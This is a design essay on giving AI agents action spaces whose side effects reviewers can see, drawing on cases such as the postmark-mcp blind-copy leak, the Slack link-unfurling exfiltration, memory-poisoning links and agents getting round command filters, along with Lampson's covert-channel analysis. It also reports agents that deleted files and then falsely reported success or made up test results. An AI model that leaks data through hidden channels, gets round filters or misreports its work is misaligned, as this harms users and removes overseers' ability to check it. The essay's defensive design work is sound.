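# Designing agent action spaces in which reviewers can see every side effect

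## What an agent's action does and what a reviewer sees

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. The model only turns text into text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the operations specified in the model's output, such as reading a file, running a program or sending an email, and returns the results to the model. According to *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026), coding agents, which write and run programs, first appeared around 2023 and came into wide use in early 2025. The paper cites an estimate of $34 billion in annualized spending on AI coding applications by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025.

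A reviewer is the person or automated checker who judges an agent's actions, before or after they run. Reviewers usually see only part of what an agent does, perhaps its closing message or an approval prompt, and an action can have effects that this view does not show. For example, an email may go to a blind-copied recipient, or a program may change a file outside the project folder or make a network call in the background. A hidden channel is any path by which an action has an effect that the reviewer is not shown. An agent's designer decides which operations it can call and what a reviewer sees of each one, and so partly controls how many hidden channels there are.

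### An agent emails a report

Suppose a manager asks an agent to email the March sales report to a colleague, Ruth. The harness gives the model this request and a description of each available tool. The model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request to run one operation with given arguments. Here the operation is sending an email, and the arguments are Ruth's address, a subject, a body and the report as an attachment. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the text the model reads next, and runs the model again. These steps repeat until the model writes a message with no tool call, such as "I've sent the March report to Ruth."

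The tool may come from a separate program. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, programs called MCP servers offer tools to agents. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that a call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, and that the server returns content. The server's own code determines what happens between the call and the response.

The messages, tool calls and tool results make up the transcript. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, when a program sends an email through Microsoft's mail interface, a successful call returns the code 202 and an empty body. This response means that the service has accepted the request, but it does not confirm delivery.

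A side effect is any change to the world, or any disclosure of information, that an action causes, intended or not. Ruth receiving the report is therefore a side effect, and so is a stranger receiving it. Some tools have no side effects. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) gives the example of a tool that adds two numbers.

The action space is the set of tool calls, with all their possible arguments, that an agent can make. Its size depends more on the arguments than on the number of tools. One condition in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) removes the predefined file tools and leaves the agent with little more than bash, a command line. The agent can still take many different actions with fewer tools, because a command line can run any program on the machine, including one that sends mail.

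### Three readers of one email

The send operation can set far more than an address and text. *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008), the email standard, defines three recipient fields: To for the primary recipients, Cc for others who get a copy, and Bcc for recipients whose addresses should be hidden from the others. A Reply-To field directs replies to a different address, and a message may carry any number of optional free-text headers. Microsoft's interface accepts attachments, custom headers, and a switch that stops the service from saving the message in the Sent Items folder. Microsoft's reference for its message-creation command also lists read receipts, delivery receipts, categories and extensions.

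One reviewer of the email to Ruth might read the agent's summary, another the tool call, and a third the mail provider's log, which records what the mail servers handled. Google's *Gmail log events* lists a field for the "envelope" address, which is used for delivery regardless of what the headers contain. Microsoft's *Run a message trace in the classic EAC in Exchange Online* describes a trace with one line per recipient. Cunningham, a consultant on Microsoft's mail software, shows that Exchange Server's tracking logs mark each recipient as To, Cc or Bcc.

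| Part of the email | Agent's summary | Tool call with named fields | Mail provider's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| To and Cc | Usually the main recipient | Every address the agent set | Every delivery address |
| Bcc | Only if the agent mentions it | Every address the agent set | The delivery address; Exchange Server also labels it as Bcc |
| Subject | Perhaps | In full | In full, or cut at 256 characters in the Exchange trace |
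| Body | A paraphrase at most | In full | In Gmail, the domains of any links; the text only with extra privileges |
| Attachments | Perhaps a name | Name and encoded contents | In Gmail, the name and a hash (a fingerprint of the file) |
| Reply-To and custom headers | Unlikely | In full, if the tool offers them | Not among the fields that Gmail lists |

The summary is the weakest of the three views and the one most users have. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) assumes that the user has seen the agent's replies but none of its tool calls, tool outputs or notes. Of 60 replies by Claude Opus 5, 82% failed the study's usability test and 78% had at least one information gap. The failure rate was highest, at 89%, when the agent had made tool calls in three or more turns before replying, which is when users most need a good summary.

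Summaries can also be false. In one run in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent told a new employee in writing that the staff handbook was attached, but its tool call contained no attachment. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that 16 of 32 reviews of coding-agent runs found inaccurate, overstated or poorly supported claims about status, such as a claim that tests had passed when the tool output showed failures. The sample is small, and nothing suggests that the agents meant to mislead. Still, a reviewer who has only the summary cannot tell whether it is accurate.

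The tool call gives a much better view, provided the reviewer can read it. Google's *Create and send email messages* documents that Gmail's sending interface takes the whole message as a single base64URL string, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. If a harness passes that call straight to a reviewer, the blind-copied address is on the screen, but the reviewer can't read it without decoding the string.

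### A working definition of visible effects

The definition that follows is this text's own and not a standard one. Let V(a,s) be everything the reviewer sees when action a runs in state s, where the state covers whatever the result depends on besides the action: files, software versions, address lists. Let E(a,s) be the effects. The effects are visible to that reviewer when, for all actions a and b and all states s and t,

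V(a,s) = V(b,t) implies E(a,s) = E(b,t).

In words, if two runs look the same to the reviewer, they had the same effects.

Actions a and b both send the report to Ruth, but b also sends a blind copy to an address outside the company, so their effects differ. Both runs can end with the same summary saying that the report was sent to Ruth, so the condition fails for a reviewer who reads only the summary. For a reviewer who reads the tool call, the condition holds on this pair because the argument lists are different.

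The MCP server can also add the blind copy, as happened in the postmark-mcp case. The agent's action is then the same in both runs, and only the state differs, with the old version of the server in s and the altered version in t. The tool calls are identical even though their effects differ. The MCP specification recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, to avoid accidental or malicious leaks. This is sensible, but the inputs are a reliable guide to the effects only as long as the server does what its description says. In this case, the reader of the provider's log can see more, because the extra delivery address appears there.

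A reviewer who sees only a command can't tell whether the script it runs has changed. For example, an agent might run the same command every evening to build the sales report. Yesterday the script added up some figures, but someone has since edited it, and today it also uploads the customer list. Showing the reviewer the script's contents would reveal this edit, but it wouldn't be enough if the script downloaded and ran a second file, because the command's effects would also depend on that file. Email distribution lists cause a milder version of the problem, since a single address stands for many people. Microsoft's documentation on preserving recipients explains that the service determines a list's membership at the time of sending, so the same call can reach different people on different days.

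V should leave out message numbers and timestamps, because they differ on every run. If V included them, no two views would ever match and the condition would hold trivially. E needs a limit too, since nobody can list everything that follows from an email once Ruth has read it. A sensible limit is the set of effects that matter under at least one rule. For a single rule, a weaker condition is enough: two runs that look the same must get the same verdict under that rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a closely related result about logs. If a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds.

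The condition must hold for every action in every state, so one action that violates it in one state is enough to refute it. Proving it requires covering everything the agent could do. A designer might manage that for a send tool with a fixed list of recipients and one attachment, but has no realistic chance of doing it for a command line.

### Where the effect gets lost

An effect can fail to reach a reviewer's mind at three different points, and each calls for a different repair.

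Sometimes no record of the effect exists. Microsoft's service stores the expanded membership of a distribution list with the sent message only when a legal hold or a retention policy covers the sender's mailbox. Blind-copied addresses stay in the sender's copy but not in the recipients' copies, so a call that turns off saving to Sent Items would seem to remove the obvious place to look for them. Nian and colleagues describe a similar gap in a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. In these cases the system has to record more, because a better screen cannot show data that was never captured.

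In other cases the side effect is recorded, but the reviewer isn't shown the record. For example, the Bcc argument is in the transcript, but the manager reads only the closing message. This is the easiest failure to fix, at least in principle, because the information already exists.

A reviewer can also fail to take in an effect that the view contains. The base64URL string is an extreme example, and a more ordinary one is an unfamiliar address, ninth in a list of twelve. The definition above does not catch this failure, because under it two different strings are two different views even if no human could say what the difference means. Visibility in the formal sense is therefore necessary for review but far from sufficient.

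### Changes and leaks

Some side effects, such as a deleted file or a cancelled meeting, change the world. Others only move information to someone who should not have it. The email to Ruth does both. In the study of harness design, a tool counts as read-only if it does not modify the workspace or the state of the harness. A web search is read-only by that definition, but it sends the search terms to another company. MCP has one label for tools that only read and another for tools that deal with the outside world, although Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that every such label is a hint and may not describe the tool faithfully. The distinction matters because people can often undo a change but can rarely take back information that someone has received.

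Measurements tend to cover the changes an agent makes better than the information it leaks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer releases have since overtaken, on 201 ordinary office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the benchmark lists the writes that the user's request authorizes. Agents made an unauthorized write in 15.2% of runs, and in 7.6% of runs such a write was visible outside the workspace. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% contained an unauthorized write. The checker ignores reads, so it would not count a secret leaked through a search query. Whether an effect is authorized also doesn't determine whether a reviewer can see it, and the benchmark doesn't measure hidden effects, since every write it counts is in the record of tool calls.

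Two kinds of leak are hard to see even in a full record. A covert channel carries information through something not built for that purpose, such as the timing of an action or the load on a shared computer. Butler Lampson introduced the term in 1973 in his work on the confinement problem. If the agent can choose the minute of the hour at which it emails Ruth, that choice can carry almost six bits (log₂ 60) to anyone who sees when the message arrives. Steganography hides a message inside content that looks ordinary, for example in the choice between "sales rose" and "sales increased" in the report.

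### Four positions

Designers can deal with hidden channels in four broad ways. They can remove the channel, for example by offering a send tool with no Bcc argument. They can show a reviewer the exact effect before approval, on a screen the agent cannot influence. They can hold the agent's changes in a staging area until a reviewer commits or discards them. Or they can record everything in an audit log and rely on people to reconstruct the agent's actions later and find what went wrong. Nian and colleagues hold that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability", which would make the log necessary whatever else the designer does.

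A real system can combine all four approaches, and the disagreement is mostly about which to rely on most. The answer depends partly on whether anyone can find and close every channel, because removal protects only against the channels that the designer thought of. If visible text can still carry a hidden message, even an exact display of the email leaves something out. Approval screens and staging areas both assume that reviewers notice what is in front of them, which depends more on people than on software. Removal also takes some useful abilities away from the agent, so its defenders need to show that it prevents more harm than monitoring the same channel would.

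## Actions whose effects reviewers have missed

An effect can become hidden from a reviewer before a tool runs, while it runs, or weeks later. The table groups hidden effects by where they arise, because that is usually where a designer has to fix them. It also lists a record where someone could have found each effect.

| Where the effect arises | Documented case | Where someone could have seen it |
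|---|---|---|
| An argument missing from the reviewer's screen | An install dialog left out the arguments of the command it was about to run | The full command |
| The tool's own code | An email tool blind-copied its developer on outgoing messages | The tool's source code, or the mail provider's log |
| A command whose text doesn't reveal what it does | A routine-looking setup command ran whatever code its script contained | The script, or a list of the files that changed |
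| Metadata and invisible characters | A code editor credited an AI assistant with work it had not done | The finished version history |
| Background calls | A chat service fetched the links in an agent's message to build previews | A record of network requests |
| Later effects | Web links tried to plant lasting preferences in AI assistants | The assistant's list of saved memories |

### An argument missing from the screen

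Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. A link on a web page can open Cursor and offer to install an MCP server. Installing one runs a command on the user's computer, so Cursor first shows a dialog for the user to check. In older versions, that dialog left out the command's arguments, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-54133*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. A user could therefore read the whole dialog and still approve a command without seeing all of it. The arguments often matter more than the command's name. If the command starts Python, for instance, the arguments specify the code that Python will run.

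Cursor's developers fixed the problem in version 1.3. Such repairs are easy because the software that draws the dialog already has the arguments and only has to show them. Showing the arguments would not have helped postmark-mcp users, because the agent's request never contained the hidden value.

### One line in postmark-mcp

Postmark is a commercial service that sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025 a developer with the username phanpak published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The server let an agent send email through Postmark. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, phanpak had copied the code from Postmark's official server of the same name on GitHub. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the npm package and had not published its own server there.

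Koi counts 15 versions that worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 then added one line of code that put a fixed address in the Bcc field of outgoing messages. Koi believes the address's domain was another of the developer's projects.

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* prints the full code of version 1.0.18 of the server. The server's send tool accepted a recipient, a subject, a plain-text body and optional fields such as attachments and a sender's address. It had no Bcc field, so the agent could not set a blind copy or see that one existed. The server built a message from the agent's values, added its own Bcc address and passed the message to Postmark. It then returned a success notice with the message's ID, the To address and the subject. Neither this reply nor the server's diagnostic output included the Bcc address.

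The agent's transcript was therefore accurate but incomplete, and a manager who read every argument before approving each call would have missed the blind copy. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reported that the new line told agents to add the copy. But the printed code contains no such instruction, so making the agent better behaved would not have reduced the leak.

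The package seems not to have copied emails based on stored templates, at least in version 1.0.18, because a second tool sent them and its code lacks the Bcc line. This would be a small exception to the claim by Koi and several news outlets that the package copied every email.

Accounts conflict on how long the package was clean before it turned malicious. Koi wrote that a tool can be "completely legitimate for months" before it turns malicious, and warned that companies might find out only after months that an assistant has been copying their mail. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* repeated the warning. The published dates, however, place all the clean versions within about two days. Snyk's timeline dates version 1.0.0 to September 15, 2025, and version 1.0.18 to September 17. The Hacker News (2025) and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP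 Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) also date the first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17.

The package was gone from npm by September 25, so new users could have installed the altered code for about eight days. The download figures fit this timeline, since Koi gives 1,500 downloads a week and The Hacker News gives 1,643 in total, little more than one week's worth. On September 26, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of faulty and malicious packages, listed the package as malicious from version 1.0.16.

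Nobody has published a count of the stolen emails. Koi offers its figure of 3,000 to 15,000 a day as a guess. It assumed that 20% of the weekly downloads were in active use, that these represented 300 separate organizations, and that each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The true number may be much lower, because one organization can download a package many times and some developers install a tool without sending real mail through it. ITPro quoted the daily range without giving Koi's assumptions.

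Koi says the scanning software it sells flagged the package because the package's behavior changed in version 1.0.16. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. This stopped new installations but left existing ones running, so each user still had to uninstall the server. Postmark also advised users to check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

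### Tools that do more than they declare

The postmark-mcp server was malicious, but a tool's description can also leave out effects for innocent reasons, for example because someone changed the code and forgot to update the text. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared 19,200 tool descriptions from 2,214 MCP servers with the code behind them. They write Ψ_claim for the set of effects that a description discloses and Ψ_act for the set that the code produces. A tool has undeclared side effects when

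Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim,

which means that the code has at least one effect missing from the description. A description that mentions an effect the code never produces does not count as a fault under this condition.

The study's example is a tool described as a weather lookup. It does look up the weather, but it also saves the city in a local history, updates a profile of the user and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may want this data for harmless reasons, such as better recommendations, but the user would have no way to know that a question about the weather had left a record in three places. The study's classification also covers tools that use a lot of computing power or disk space without disclosing it.

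Shi and colleagues had a language model compare each tool's description with its code. Because models tend to give the answer a question implies, they asked it once whether the two were consistent and once whether they were inconsistent, then used another query to resolve any conflict. The model found a mismatch in 9.93% of cases, or about 1,900 tools. The share with hidden side effects is smaller, since most mismatches concerned what the tool could do, and the most common fault was a description that listed functions the code lacked. A small fraction of the servers accounted for most of the faulty tools, so a typical server is probably more reliable than the average suggests.

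Large vendors' tools have also made changes that users didn't request. In March 2026 a developer, Zach Manson, published a screenshot of a pull request (a proposed change to a project, with a description for reviewers) in which GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, was supposed to correct typos. Heise online's *Advertisement or tip?* reports that the corrected text also recommended a productivity app called Raycast, and that a search found the same tip in about 11,000 pull requests. An HTML comment, invisible on the normal page, marked the tips in the underlying text. Manson told TechSpot that he hadn't known Copilot could edit other people's descriptions.

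Unlike the blind copy, the tip was visible once it appeared, but the user had no warning that a request to fix typos could lead to an advertisement. GitHub stopped adding the tips after complaints, and a member of the Copilot team called them "the wrong judgement call".

### Commands that look routine

The text of a command may not show what the script it runs will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which the command was `python3 setup.py`. A user who approved this ordinary-looking line would also have approved any code hidden in the script.

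Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing access to files. Users had filed 205 of them as GitHub issues, and the others came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US vulnerability database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They analyzed 100 reports by hand to define their categories, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels and refined the definitions.

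The collection contains 158 incidents of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. The percentages below cover the 207 incidents and attacks, each excluding reports in which the relevant fact was unknown. Overwritten files account for 44% of these cases, deletions for 39% and leaked secrets for 17%. In 42% of cases the harm reached outside the project folder, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets such as passwords and keys (13%). A reviewer who checks only the project's own changes would miss this outside harm. In one case an agent installing an MCP server corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, and the user lost all the server configurations and access tokens in it.

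The agents often failed to report the harm they had done. One wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, recognized the harm and apologized in 21%, and misreported what had happened in 11%, for example by claiming to have fixed bugs that were still there or by making up test results. Zhong and colleagues call this misreporting lying, though a public report can usually establish only that the statement was false. Either way, a reviewer who asks the agent whether anything went wrong will often get an inaccurate answer.

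Most users in the sample (83%) noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed it later, and 8% remained unaware (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding). People can't report harm they never discover, so the 8% are cases that security researchers brought to light, typically silent thefts of login credentials. The share of harm that goes unnoticed in everyday use is therefore probably higher, perhaps much higher. The 42% is likewise a share of reported harm, not an estimate of how often agents damage files outside a project.

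Many harnesses try to handle dangerous commands with a filter, which compares a command's text with a list of patterns, then allows the command, blocks it or asks the user. Zhong and colleagues found that the default lists in six major harnesses ranged from about 150 rules in Claude Code to none in Cursor. They attribute 52 of the 290 reports partly to what they call effect-blind filters, which check a command's text but not its effect.

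Such filters fail for two reasons. Many commands can have the same effect, so a rule against `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, doesn't stop a Python program from deleting the same file. A single command can also have many effects, depending on its arguments and the state of the machine. Adding rules closes particular gaps, but a machine that can run new programs can always run one that the rules don't cover. A further 77 reports involve a related gap, in which the harness restricted its own file tools but the agent could get the same result through the command line. For example, an agent that could not open a file with the harness's reading tool printed its contents with a shell command.

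Asking a person instead of a filter doesn't solve the problem if the person sees the same text. Zhong and colleagues attribute 31 reports to uninformative approval prompts. In an example from Codex, the user asked the agent to replace one word in a file just outside the project. The prompt showed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the edit and searched for the result. The user approved it and chose not to be asked again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. That choice permits far more than changing one word. A list of the files each command changed would be more useful. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that provides such a list and holds the changes for review.

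### Metadata and look-alike letters

Programmers commonly use git to keep a history of changes to their work. Each saved change, or commit, has a message that can end with lines of metadata, such as a co-author credit. In April 2026 Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, began crediting Copilot as co-author by default. It's FOSS's *Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot as a Git Co-Author* traces this to a change in one default setting, which a member of the VS Code team approved without a release note. The credit appeared on work that people had done entirely by themselves, even when they had switched off the editor's AI features.

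The editor added the line crediting Copilot after users had finished the commit, so it never appeared in the window where they write and check the message. One developer deleted Copilot's suggested message, wrote a new one, and still found Copilot's name in the history. The VS Code team apologized, turned the default off again in version 1.119, and fixed the bug that credited Copilot for work it hadn't done. It also promised to ask for consent before adding such a line. A false credit does little damage, but any approval system should avoid saving a different text from the one the user checked.

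Text can also contain characters that a reader cannot see or tell apart. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes some with no visible shape. In May 2025, GitHub began to show a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text, which it said can make code look one way and be interpreted another, "especially by AI" (GitHub, 2025). A file that looks harmless to a person may therefore contain instructions for an agent. GitHub advises opening flagged files in an editor that highlights hidden characters and checking whether those characters are necessary.

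The warning did not help with letters that are visible but look identical. As a test, James Fuller, a contributor to the data transfer program curl, submitted a large cleanup of the project's scripts in which he had replaced one letter in a web address with a look-alike, a change that can send a program to a different website. Neither the human reviewers nor the project's automated checks caught it. The project's account, on daniel.haxx.se (2025), reproduces the trick with a Latin "g" and an Armenian letter. GitHub's comparison page marked the text as changed, but both versions looked the same on the screen, so a reader could not tell what had changed.

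The curl team added an automated check that scans every file and rejects unusual characters outside a short list of exceptions. This suits curl, whose files consist almost entirely of basic English letters and symbols, but it would be less practical for a project that must include Greek or Chinese text. After the post appeared, GitHub told the post's author that it was working on its own fix.

### Images and links that load by themselves

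Ordinary software makes network requests without anyone clicking. To display an image from the web, for example, a chat window has to request it from a server, and the address it requests can contain data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how text on a web page may trick an agent into loading an address that includes something private, such as the user's email address, which whoever runs the server can then read in its logs. The user may notice nothing, because the request can come from an embedded image or a link preview while the agent's written answer looks normal.

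OpenAI's system checks whether the exact address an agent is about to load already appears in an index of public web pages, compiled by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. If it does, the agent can load it automatically. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation. OpenAI chose this over limiting agents to well-known websites because some trusted sites redirect visitors to other sites, and frequent false alarms teach people to click through warnings. In another post, OpenAI describes a version of this safeguard that shows the user the information about to be sent and asks for confirmation.

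The index check shows the user a background request while they can still stop it, without prompting them for every ordinary page. OpenAI acknowledges that the check guards only against leaks through the address and does not make the page itself trustworthy. An agent could in principle still leak information through its choice among several public addresses, just as it could through the minute it chooses to send an email.

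Sometimes the request comes from another company's software, which the agent's designer has less control over. Slack, a workplace chat service, fetches the links in a message to show previews of them. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how this feature could leak data through an MCP server that Anthropic had published for Slack. An agent that read malicious text could post a link containing private data, and Slack would send that data to the attacker's server when it fetched the link, without anyone clicking. A reviewer of the tool call would have seen the agent doing its job of posting a message and could have read the link, but nothing in the call showed that Slack would fetch it.

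The advisory rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* lists all default installations as affected. Anthropic had stopped maintaining the server, so *Security Advisory*, by the flaw's discoverer, Embrace The Red, advised users to assess the risk and apply a patch themselves. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, had already pointed out that a program posting to Slack can switch off previews with two settings in the message. This stops the background request, though readers lose the small convenience of previews.

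Viewing a log can trigger the same kind of request. PromptArmor, a security firm, reported that OpenAI's log pages for developers displayed images in logged responses. Suppose an application removes a suspicious image from an answer, and the user marks the resulting empty reply as bad. A developer who opens the log to investigate could then load the image and cause the leak that the application had prevented. Tools for reviewing agents should therefore show logged content as plain text by default.

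### Effects that arrive later

Many AI assistants store facts and preferences in a memory that carries over between conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to write to this memory. Over 60 days, its security researchers identified 50 different prompts from 31 companies, attached to links that often appeared as "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a link opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing both a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar. All 31 companies were real businesses, and some operated in health or finance, where a biased recommendation could do serious harm.

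The user receives the summary they wanted and has little reason to look further. If the instruction works, the assistant recommends that company in a different conversation, perhaps weeks later, and a reviewer who reads only the later conversation will not find the cause. Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many succeeded. It says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior people had reported earlier. Its defenses include filtering out known kinds of malicious prompt and separating the user's instructions from outside content. Users of Microsoft's Copilot can also view and delete their saved memories, but this only helps people who think to check.

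A changed file can have delayed effects too. Three of the reports that Zhong and colleagues cite involve agents that changed the security settings of the user's code editor. Such an edit may be a single line in a text file, and it has no effect until the editor next uses that setting. Scheduled jobs can delay effects in the same way. If an agent edits the script that produces a nightly sales report, the new code first runs that night, after the agent has finished and the reviewer has gone home. A reviewer who checks the edit before then can only predict its effects.

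Automations that respond to a change are harder to predict, because someone else may have set them up. In August 2026, GitHub turned off three settings that it had enabled for users of its Code Quality product (GitHub, 2026). The settings made Copilot review every pull request, including unfinished drafts, and review it again whenever someone pushed (uploaded) further changes. Users had told GitHub that adding a reviewer should be their choice. GitHub did not change settings that users had edited, and anyone who wants the automatic reviews can turn them back on.

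The automations that a push starts can have larger effects than an unwanted review. A push to one repository may only store the new code, while an identical tool call in another may also publish a website. To judge a push in advance, a reviewer needs to see both the changes it contains and the automations it will start.

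## The case for removing hidden channels from the action space

Reviewers don't need to check for effects that the agent cannot cause. If the send tool has no way to add a blind copy, nobody has to search a log for one or rely on the manager to notice it in an approval prompt. Removing actions can also satisfy the earlier definition of visibility, which requires runs that look alike to the reviewer to have the same effects. When two actions look alike but have different effects, a designer can either show the reviewer enough to tell them apart or remove one of them.

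In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text it reads as instructions. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be "impossible" for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can reliably guarantee this, so they limit what the agent can do.

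### Lampson's confinement problem

The argument is much older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program, which he called a service. For example, a company might use a payroll program it doesn't fully trust to process its staff records. The service can harm the customer by doing the job badly or by passing the customer's data to the program's owner. If the output is wrong, the customer can use it as evidence to claim compensation, but a leak usually leaves no evidence, since the output is correct and the original data is still in place.

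Agents have the same problem. In the *Silent Egress* (2026) tests, checks on the agent's visible answer missed 95% of successful leaks. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a log may not help either, because after malicious text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log contains only a successful, authorized call. Review after the event is therefore weakest against leaks.

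Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem. A service with memory could keep the data until its owner next called it, so he required a confined program to remember nothing between calls. He then listed six other ways a service could leak data. It could write the data to a permanent file in its owner's directory, or to a temporary file that the owner reads before it disappears. It could send a message to a program that the owner controls. It could encode information in the bill for its work. It could signal by opening and closing a shared file, because another program can detect whether the file is free. Finally, it could vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program could detect the signal from changes in speed.

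The simplest remedy is total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson considered this impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak. An agent under this rule would have no tools. His more permissive rule of transitivity lets a confined program call another program if the customer either trusts that program or confines it too. For an agent, this rule applies to MCP servers. The postmark-mcp server was neither trustworthy nor confined, so no restriction on the agent alone would have stopped the server's blind copies.

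Some output has to leave even a well-confined program. For instance, the service's owner needs a copy of the bill, and a service that sets the amount can leak information by charging $41.07 instead of $41.08. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but not to zero. Under his stricter rule of masking, the customer determines everything the service puts into such a channel. He compared this to a purchase order, on which the customer writes an amount calculated from the vendor's published prices, and the vendor can only accept or refuse. Because the service no longer chooses the amount, it cannot hide information in it.

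Masking also has to cover speed and system load, which the customer cannot write on an order. Lampson's rule of enforcement therefore requires the operating system to make the program's behavior match the customer's specification, perhaps by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk reads. This can take a lot of time and computing resources. For customers who can tolerate some leakage, he suggested the less demanding option of capping its rate, an approach government security standards later adopted.

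### Redesigning the email tool

These rules suggest how to rebuild the tool that sends Ruth her report. The designer first removes the Bcc field. The harness must also reject calls with unexpected fields. It must not accept a whole message as one encoded string, as Gmail's interface does, because the string can contain a Bcc header. It should also reject line breaks in the subject, since a line break in an email's header section can start a new header.

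Even without Bcc, the agent could send the report to a stranger by putting the stranger's address in the To field, where Ruth would at least see it, or by sending a separate email that Ruth would never see. The designer therefore replaces free-form addresses with a list of approved contacts. The agent picks a contact, and the harness looks up the address. The agent must not be able to edit this list, which should exclude distribution lists because their membership can change.

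Nylas, a company whose software connects applications to email accounts, describes a similar check. A piece of code called a wrapper handles every message and rejects any with a To, Cc or Bcc address outside an approved set of domains. For replies, Nylas recommends that the wrapper take the recipients from the original thread and let the agent write only the body, so that an instruction hidden in an incoming email can't add an address.

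A list of approved domains still allows an email to the wrong person at an approved company. Nylas suggests catching such mistakes with a dry run, in which the wrapper returns the intended recipients without sending anything, and reviewing at least 14 days of results before the agent goes live. But the sample code returns only the To addresses, so a blind copy to the wrong person at an approved company would pass the domain check and not appear in the results. Removing the Bcc field from the tool would prevent this.

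Next, the harness takes over the parts of the message that the agent doesn't need to control. It sets the Reply-To address and any custom headers, and it always saves a copy to Sent Items. The agent fills in only the month in the subject and body templates, and the harness attaches that month's report.

The last step is to run the tool where it can connect only to the mail provider. This would stop a tool from secretly reporting to an analytics service, as in the weather example. It would not have stopped postmark-mcp, whose blind copies traveled through Postmark, the one service the tool had to reach. So the designer also needs to inspect the code that builds the final message, or add a separate recipient check between the tool and the provider.

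### Counting the remaining choices

A designer can calculate how much information the rebuilt tool could still leak. If the agent can make N distinguishable calls, one call can carry at most log₂ N bits. A 200-character free-text field with a 64-symbol alphabet can carry up to 1,200 bits, or six per character, while a menu of eight options can carry at most three bits.

When the choices are independent, their numbers multiply and their bits add up. The table assumes 16 approved contacts, eight templates and 12 months.

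| Part of the email | Original tool | Rebuilt tool | Bits the agent can still choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Any addresses in To and Cc | One of 16 contacts | 4 |
| Blind copy | Any addresses | No such field | 0 |
| Reply-To and custom headers | Free text | Set by the harness | 0 |
| Subject and body | Free text | One of eight templates | 3 |
| Month | Free text | One of 12 months | 3.6 |
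| Attachment | Any file | The report for that month | 0 |

The agent can make 16 × 8 × 12 = 1,536 different calls, so each email carries at most 10.6 bits. To use all 10.6 bits, an attacker would have to agree on a code with the agent in advance and find out which recipient, template and month it chose.

The limit applies to a single email, so the total leak also depends on how many emails the agent sends. Nylas suggests a starting cap of 50 messages an hour. At that rate, the rebuilt tool could leak about 530 bits an hour, enough for four 128-bit encryption keys. A lower cap reduces this in proportion. Choosing the minute in which to send would add the almost six bits counted earlier, but the harness can remove that choice by sending queued mail at a fixed time, which applies Lampson's masking and enforcement to email.

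A count of bits doesn't measure harm. A single bit can reveal whether a company will accept a takeover offer. The count also leaves out changes to the world. A menu of eight options carries only three bits even if one of the options deletes every customer record. Each option therefore has to be safe in itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an "action-selector" pattern that works this way, in which the model only matches a request to a list of predefined actions. Their example is a customer service agent that can fetch a link to the customer's last order or send the customer to the password change page.

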